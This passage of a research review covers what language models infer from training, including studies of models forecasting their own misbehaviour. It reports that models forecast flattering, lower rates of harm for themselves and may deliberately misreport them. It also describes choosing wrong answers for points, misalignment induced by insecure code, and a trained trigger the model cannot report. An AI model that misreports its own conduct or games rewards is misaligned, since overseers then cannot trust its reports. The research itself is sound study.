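The forecasts might also have failed because the models all behave alike, which would leave nothing individual to know. To check, the researchers estimated how much of the measurable variation in each model's behaviour the other models' behaviour could not account for:

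individual share = 1 − (r_others / ceiling)²

r_others is the correlation between the model's rates and the average rates of other models. The share was about 4% for knowledge questions, since most models find the same subjects hard. It was about 97% when the model played an airline's customer-service agent and the user demanded something the airline's policy forbade. The models had the most to know about themselves in that evaluation, but their forecasts scored only 0.11 even when they could see the items. It is a hard test, though, because the model saw only the start of a long conversation and the score is based on seven conditions.

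Blandfort and Pawar found that forecasts made with the exact test items still had a small positive correlation (0.12) with a model's own behaviour after they accounted for other models' average behaviour. The correlation appeared mainly in the evaluations of demographic bias and caving. It could reflect some self-knowledge, but a model that reads the test items more perceptively than the others would produce the same result.

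#### A more flattering answer

Models forecast different rates when asked about "you" than when asked about AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, they forecast rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves, or 9 points lower when they could see the test items. On knowledge questions, where a high rate is good, they forecast higher rates for themselves.

Asking about AI in general removed much of this flattery but did not make the forecasts more accurate overall. When models were given only a description, their forecasts were off by an average of 25 points for themselves and 27 points for AI in general. On the test that gave the wrong answer a higher score, they overestimated the rate by 31 points when asked about AI in general, while their forecasts for themselves were only 2 points too low on average.

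One reason for the difference is that models seem to treat "would you" as a question about policy. In a follow-up with the six smaller models, 72% of answers about themselves were exactly zero, compared with 49% when the question had a different subject but was otherwise identical. The effect was stronger when the question named the misconduct. One Gemini model's average forecast fell from 75% to 0% once the question explained that the behaviour meant choosing a wrong answer for points.

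The models might have known their rates and withheld them. To test this, Blandfort and Pawar tried a survey method for embarrassing questions, in which the model reads a list of behaviours and states only how many it would engage in. This recovered no information about the rates. Asking in slang, with a reassurance that models do this all the time, worked only for Llama 4 Maverick, on one evaluation. The researchers accept that they can't fully separate ignorance from deliberate misreporting.

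#### Frontier models

Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were not clearly better than the smaller models at predicting their own behaviour. The comparison covers four evaluations without long interactions, because some frontier models never misbehaved in the others, which left no variation to predict. When forecasting from a description, the frontier models scored 0.02 higher than the smaller models, with a confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.17. When given the exact items, they averaged 0.36, compared with 0.32 for the smaller models, and their forecasts fitted the smaller models' behaviour about as well as their own.

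The interval is wide enough to include a worthwhile improvement. Before scoring the final test, Blandfort and Pawar registered a stronger claim: that any advantage of frontier models would be below 0.05. The data could not support it. They ran the models between June and August 2026, with little or no written reasoning. GPT-6 Astra, which can chain more facts internally than its predecessors, came out afterwards. If models predict themselves by simulating their answers, Astra might predict single answers better, but would not necessarily estimate rates better.

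### Why training on a model's own record moves the target

Developers could try to supply the missing knowledge by training a model on its own measured rates. Blandfort and Pawar did this with four models. They gave each model sample questions of a certain kind, asked how many out of 100 such questions it would answer "yes" to, and trained it to answer with its measured rate.

They then tested new categories of question, using a measure on which models differ a good deal: how much more readily a model endorses a behaviour when that means saying "yes" than when it means saying "no". They call this the acquiescence gap. The trained model could be scored against its current gap or the one it had when the researchers collected the records:

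| Model | Correlation with own gap before training | With current gap after training | With earlier gap after training | Average change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.04 |

All four models got better at predicting their own behaviour, but the training also changed that behaviour. Afterwards, Qwen's predictions matched its earlier behaviour better than its current behaviour. Researchers could measure the new behaviour and train the model again, but that might cause another change. The process would finish only when training a model on a record of its behaviour no longer changed that behaviour. Gemma nearly reached that point in one round.

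Blandfort and Pawar say the same of Llama, whose behaviour changed most, but the figures in the table do not fit that description well. Llama's predictions matched its current behaviour better than its earlier behaviour, much as GPT-4o's predictions had changed along with its answers.

The improvement also did not carry over consistently to the nine evaluations, or to forecasts in which the model saw the exact items. The models' self-reports on demographic bias did improve, but partly because the models behaved more like each other, which makes any general forecast more accurate.

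The researchers then repeated the training method of Binder and colleagues. Llama's accuracy at predicting properties of single answers rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation for its forecasts from a description barely changed, from 0.18 to 0.19. Three other models had similar results, so learning to predict single answers does not teach a model how it tends to behave.

Blandfort and Pawar offer an explanation they have not tested. A model forms its answer to one prompt during the forward pass that reads the prompt, so training only has to connect the question to information already there. How often the model behaves a certain way across many situations does not appear in any single pass. Training can then only add a fact about one kind of question, such as "I say yes to 83 in 100 of these", which would not help with other kinds. Blandfort and Pawar propose checking whether a classifier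 can find a model's rates in its internal activity as it answers.

### Knowing a trait without knowing the rates

The models fine-tuned to gamble could describe themselves as risk-seeking, while ordinary models could barely predict where they were likely to misbehave. These results are compatible because the experiments made different comparisons. Vaugrante and colleagues compared versions of a model and found that GPT-4.1's rating of its own harmfulness rose and fell with its behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar compared situations within one model. A model could correctly report that it has become harmful without being able to predict whether it lies more about politics or about money.

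The strength of the trait probably matters too. Fine-tuning on thousands of risky choices pushes one trait hard in one direction, while a model's natural tendencies are numerous, often mild and dependent on the situation. In partial support of this account, Bozoukov and colleagues found that adding a single vector was enough to produce both risky choices and the matching self-description. The experiments do not show whether natural tendencies lack such a vector, or whether self-descriptions become less accurate as a trained habit weakens. After GPT-4.1 nano was retrained on correct trivia answers, it still behaved harmfully but mostly stopped saying that it did, which hints that its self-description followed the latest training more closely than its behaviour did.

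Models may also find it easier to report the direction of a tendency than its rate. The coin experiments fit this idea, since GPT-4 could identify which way a coin was biased but had trouble telling a 70% bias from an 80% one. Two results count against this being the whole explanation. Plunkett and colleagues' models reported numerical weights with moderate accuracy, so models can sometimes report amounts as well. Blandfort and Pawar also asked models only which of two situations would make them more likely to act in a certain way. This raised the correlation from 0.04 to 0.22 when the models had only descriptions, but when they had the exact items the correlation was 0.22, no better than when they were asked for rates.

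Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by training copies of one model to gamble in 55%, 70%, 85% or 100% of choices, with each copy gambling more in some areas of life than in others. They would then ask each copy how often it gambles in each area, and how often AI agents in general do. If accuracy depends on the strength of the trained tendency, the 55% copy should describe itself much less accurately than the 100% copy. If models can report their overall tendency but not their rates in particular situations, the copies' answers should rank them correctly by how often they gamble but fail to identify where each gambles most.

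## How separate documents combine, and what the cases share

Every term of the training loss scores one token of one document, as the case for the first prediction says, but all the terms adjust the same weights. When a model trains on its fortieth coin flip, its prediction depends on weights that the first 39 flips have already changed. Evidence can therefore build up in the weights even if no document refers to any other.

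### A coin stored as one number

Imagine a model that consists of a single number θ and gives heads the probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

At θ = 0 it treats the coin as fair, and higher values of θ favour heads. Each training document reports one flip, h, which is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Gradient descent on the usual loss then follows a simple rule, where η is the size of the step:

θ ← θ + η (h − p)

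With η = 0.1, the first four flips might go like this:

| Flip | Result | p before the flip | Change to θ | θ afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heads | 0.500 | +0.050 | 0.050 |
| 2 | Heads | 0.512 | +0.049 | 0.099 |
| 3 | Tails | 0.525 | −0.052 | 0.046 |
| 4 | Heads | 0.512 | +0.049 | 0.095 |

If the coin lands heads 70% of the time, the average change per flip is

η [0.7 (1 − p) − 0.3 p] = η (0.7 − p)

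This is positive while p is below 0.7 and negative above it, so θ settles near 0.85, where p equals 0.7. At that point, seven heads add 0.03 each and three tails subtract 0.07 each, so the changes cancel. If p starts at 0.5, it averages about 0.68 after 100 flips. The 70% rate does not appear in any single flip, and θ does not store individual flips.

The step size determines how much evidence the model combines. With η = 0.1, p wanders around 0.7 by roughly five percentage points, about as precise as an estimate from counting 95 flips. With η = 0.01, it is as precise as a count of about 950 flips but takes ten times as long to approach 0.7. θ is like a running number that the person in Evans's example, who sees one flip a day, could keep on paper and adjust daily to detect a bias.

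The same idea works for the unknown city if we replace θ with a latitude and a longitude. Each distance moves the point slightly towards a circle around a known city, and these movements balance near Paris.

The example forces all the flips to share one number, so it doesn't explain why a large model, which has room to memorise documents separately, would combine them. It also doesn't explain how a model could put what it has learned into words, since a model that consists of θ can predict flips but can't produce the sentence "this coin favours heads".

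### A new name for an old concept

Steven Byrnes, commenting on the 2024 experiments, suggested how a model might become able to put the function into words. GPT-4 can discuss the function x − 176 whether or not anyone has written about it, so it must already be able to represent that function. In his account, when fine-tuning begins, the unfamiliar name f activates many such concepts very weakly and more or less at random. Each update strengthens the link from f to x − 176 because that link improves the predictions. By the end, f activates the concept strongly, and the model can define the function as it always could.

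On this account, fine-tuning adds one connection to those already built in pretraining. Another commenter thought it was a coincidence that a model trained only to predict a function's outputs could also write down the function's definition. Byrnes disagreed, because linking a function to its written form helps a model predict computer code and maths homework. He also doubted that "reasoning" was the right word for any of this.

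Evans replied that models learned the training task far more reliably than they stated the hidden fact, which is a problem for this account. If one concept produced both the predictions and the definition, a model that did well on one should tend to do well on the other, but the correlation was only about 0.16. A co-author also found that, for the function 1.75x, one model's predictions were much closer to the true function than to the definitions it had offered.

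This is evidence, though not strong, against the simplest version of Byrnes's account. The co-author thought wrong predictions often looked like noise or slips in calculation, not like correct outputs of the wrong function. Two abilities that depend on the same concept can be only weakly correlated if each has its own sources of error.

A later experiment gives Byrnes better support and adds a condition. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) took a relation that models had already learned, such as which continent a place is in, and assigned each continent an arbitrary animal. If Europe's animal was the crab, a training sentence might say that Italy's emblem in a certain novel shows the crab. The sentences never mentioned continents. The researchers then asked the models for the emblem of a European place that the training sentences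 had not mentioned, such as Munich.

They repeated this with 70 relations and 11 models. Before fine-tuning, they measured how well a linear classifier could read the original answer, here the continent, from the model's internal activity on the place name. Within each model, this measure correlated with later success at 0.87 to 0.92. The model's accuracy in recalling the original facts was a weaker predictor. The classifier measure still correlated with success at 0.70 to 0.82 after the researchers controlled for recall, the size of the relation and how often the subjects appear in pretraining text.

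The models' mistakes also fitted this pattern. When a model gave Munich the animal for Asia, Asia was more likely to be among the classifier's top guesses for Munich than among the model's own answers before fine-tuning. So besides knowing a fact, a model seems to need it in a form that fine-tuning can easily attach something to. The evidence is correlational, since Mehri and Schütze compared different relations and did not change how a model stored any of them. But every model learned its training examples perfectly, so the differences in generalisation can't come from how well the models learned those examples.

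How a model stores its knowledge may also be less stable than expected. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) took published copies of OLMo 3, saved at many points during pretraining, and fine-tuned them on the city, function and insecure-code tasks. Some copies generalised and others from nearby points did not, although the pretraining loss and ordinary test scores looked stable throughout. Fine-tuning on the insecure code made some copies more misaligned and others slightly safer.

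The same instability appeared without fine-tuning. When Wen and colleagues put harmless facts about Hitler in the prompt, the 32-billion-weight model named him correctly about 90% of the time once it had been pretrained on two trillion tokens. But its accuracy on further questions, such as the name of his doctor, swung between 20% and 95% from one saved copy of the model to the next. The researchers suspect that general solutions compete for limited space with shallow patterns learned early, and that recent training data determines which prevails. If so, a result from one finished model may partly depend on when its developers stopped training it.

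### One vector, many directions

The steering-vector explanation makes Byrnes's account testable. Wang and colleagues proposed that a model already represents the relevant concept, that many of its abilities draw on this representation, and that fine-tuning finds a push towards it. If so, the push alone should be enough to produce the generalisation. They froze Gemma 3 and trained a single vector, which they added to its activity at one layer. For the cities and functions, they added it only at the tokens of the code name. These vectors generalised at least as well as fine-tuned adapters. Bozoukov and colleagues later found much the same for self-descriptions, using an adapter of the smallest possible size.

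An obvious way to make "City 12345" mean London is to take the model's average activity on "London", subtract its activity on the code name, and add the difference wherever the code name appears. This worked well in early layers, but the trained vectors pointed in very different directions from this one, and training again from another random start gave yet another direction. Many different vectors can apparently make the later layers treat a code name as London, so "a link to the concept" is a loose description. The words closest to the vector for Tokyo had no obvious link to the city, and included "engender" and "URI".

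A fixed vector can produce behaviour that depends on the prompt. Wang and colleagues trained one to make the model take risks only when a trigger was present. Although they added the same vector at the end of every prompt, the model took risks almost only after the trigger. Their preliminary explanation is that the vector changes which earlier tokens the model attends to, so that it detects the trigger if there is one. The vector produced this behaviour, but the model could not report that it had a trigger.

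A recent result suggests that a single direction is not always enough. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) studied models trained to explain their own behaviour, using labels that stayed fixed while the behaviour drifted. After full fine-tuning, the explanations fitted the models' new behaviour better than their original behaviour. Adapters limit how many directions a change can use. Only sufficiently large adapters reproduced this effect, even though behaviour drifted with adapters of every size.

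### Why a model with room to memorise generalises anyway

*Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) addresses the gap left by the coin example. If the training data says that Alice lives in Paris, Alice speaks French and Raul lives in Paris, will the model conclude that Raul speaks French, or will it just store the three facts?

Huang and colleagues analysed a model with one attention layer, the part of a language model that carries information between tokens. Such a layer multiplies its input by two tables of weights in turn. Theorists often merge the two tables into one because the merged version can compute the same functions, but Huang and colleagues proved that merging them changes what the layer learns.

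A small case shows why. Write the learned associations with a column each for Alice and Raul and a row each for "Paris" and "French", where x is the unknown strength of the link from Raul to "French":

[1, 1; 1, x]

As in the example of the reversed couples, gradient descent tends towards a small table, but the two versions measure size differently:

two tables (nuclear norm): √(3 + x² + 2|1 − x|), smallest at x = 1

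one merged table (Frobenius norm): √(3 + x²), smallest at x = 0

The version with two tables therefore links Raul to French, and the merged version leaves the link at zero. In the full proof, the merged version gives every possible language exactly the same score. With two tables, the right language beats each wrong answer by at least

min(√(m_train / m_test), 1)

where m_train is the number of people per city whose language appears in the training data and m_test is the number whose language does not. The units are such that the training answers win by at least 1. With one person of each kind for every three of the other, as in the researchers' own test of the one-layer model, the minimum is √(1/3), or about 0.58. In that test both versions reached zero training loss, but only the one with two tables also reached zero loss on the missing facts.

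This is a direct counterexample to the claim that a model learns only what training directly rewards. The two versions are trained on the same data with the same loss and can represent the same functions, but only one makes the inference. The proof is limited to a single layer with part of the attention mechanism held fixed. It also deals with an easier problem than the unknown city, because some training sentences state a person's language, whereas no document named City 50337.

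The one-layer model doesn't go from Raul to Paris and then from Paris to French when someone asks. Training has already tied Raul to French. This also means that nothing checks whether the tie makes sense. Huang and colleagues tested this on five language models with seven to nine billion weights, using invented people. Every person came with one fact, but only a fifth came with the fact that went with it. The score is the average rank of the right answer among ten candidates, where 0 is best:

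| Fact and what goes with it | Range of scores across the five models |
|---|---|
| City and its real language | 0.00–0.13 |
| City and a wrong language | 0.19–4.55 |
| Country and programming language | 0.15–3.63 |
| Profession and colour | 0.82–1.84 |
| Sport and music | 0.17–1.28 |

The models inferred real languages almost perfectly. They also learned many of the arbitrary pairings, from as few as four people per pairing. For example, they would infer that Raul programs in Java because other people in his city do. Huang and colleagues call this hallucination and attribute it to the same mechanism that produces the correct inferences.

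The evidence for the arbitrary pairings is more mixed than that summary suggests. Five of the ten candidates are the wrong type of answer, so a model that knew only that the answer should be a colour, and picked a colour at random, would score 2. Of the 20 scores for arbitrary pairings, 17 beat that, but several only just did, and Qwen-2 did much worse on two of the pairings. "Hallucination" is also a slightly unfair word, because the pairing held for everyone in the training data and a careful reader might well have drawn the same conclusion. Knowledge from pretraining still made a clear difference, since every model did better with real languages than with wrong ones.

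### The six cases side by side

The two tables below cover the same six groups of experiments. The results are examples, chosen from the main experiment in each group.

| Case | What the model trained on | What researchers asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented chatbots | Descriptions of each chatbot's job | A reply in the role of the chatbot | 17% correct on average with varied wording |
| Reversed and two-step facts | New facts in one order, or in separate documents | The fact backwards, or both facts combined | No better than chance |
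| Cities, coins and functions | Single distances, flips or outputs | The hidden city, bias or definition | City named correctly 56% of the time |
| Fine-tuned habits | Examples of risky choices or insecure code | A description of itself | Often correct when the question named the trait |
| Inferred characters | Insecure code, or 90 facts that fit Hitler | Open questions, or its name | Malicious answers, or "Adolf Hitler" |
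| Self-prediction | Records of its own answers | A property of its next answer | 49% correct for GPT-4o |

| Case | Control | What pretraining had supplied | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented chatbots | The model before fine-tuning (2%) | German, antonyms, calling codes | Identical copies of a description; most jobs when the link took two documents |
| Reversed and two-step facts | A random name, or another question's city | Nothing about the invented people | Rewording, larger models and worked examples |
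| Cities, coins and functions | The same answers under shuffled names | Geography, arithmetic, the idea of a biased coin | Ankara; chaining two functions |
| Fine-tuned habits | Retraining on good examples | Notions of risk and harm | Broad questions; some harmful models that called themselves responsible |
| Inferred characters | Secure code, or insecure code the user had asked for | Villains, and Hitler's biography | Some smaller models; political views from sports teams |
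| Self-prediction | Another model trained on the same records (37%) | The ability to produce the answer itself | Long answers; rates of behaviour across situations |

Most of the successes involve something the model could already discuss before fine-tuning, such as Paris, German, risk or Hitler. The clearest failures involve links between two new things. In the two-step experiments by Balesni and colleagues, for example, Llama 3 8B could sometimes go from an invented person to the creator of Scala, but no model could go from one invented fact to another. Byrnes's account explains part of that difference. A link to Scala connects the person to everything the model learned about Scala in pretraining, while a link to an invented spouse leads to a name with almost no associations. The account does not explain why the models failed completely, since they had learned the spouse's birthplace in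 fine-tuning and could recall it when asked directly.

Models don't always infer a hidden fact that is familiar, and they can sometimes infer one that isn't. GPT-3.5 mistook Ankara for Istanbul, although it surely knew both. GPT-4o could partly report hundreds of random preference weights, and Qwen3-14B could sometimes run newly invented programs, though both tasks built on familiar parts. There are few tests of unfamiliar hidden facts, partly because researchers chose tasks they expected to work. Evans co-authored the main paper in all six cases, so the choice of tasks reflects one research group's hunches more than a reader might assume from the number of papers.

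The chatbot experiments failed without varied wording and had some success with it. Varied wording was also necessary for the invented programs, but it did not help with reversed facts when all the versions kept the same order. It is not always necessary. Balesni and colleagues did not reword the facts that linked invented people to real things such as Scala. They trained the model on the same sentences several times with a carefully chosen learning rate, and it could still combine those facts with facts it had learned earlier.

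Models were usually better at the task they were trained on than at describing what they had learned from it. This was true of the functions, the recipes without garlic and the trigger that Gemma 3 responded to but could not report. The coins are a partial exception, because GPT-4 could report which side a coin was biased toward even though its predictions exaggerated the bias.

Larger or newer models did better in the experiments on chatbots, hidden facts and chains of familiar facts, and GPT-4o became more misaligned than GPT-3.5 Turbo after training on insecure code. But Berglund and colleagues found no improvement on reversed facts across four sizes of GPT-3. The smaller of two Llama 3 models was better at stating hidden values in the parity task, and frontier models had no clear advantage in forecasting their own misbehaviour.
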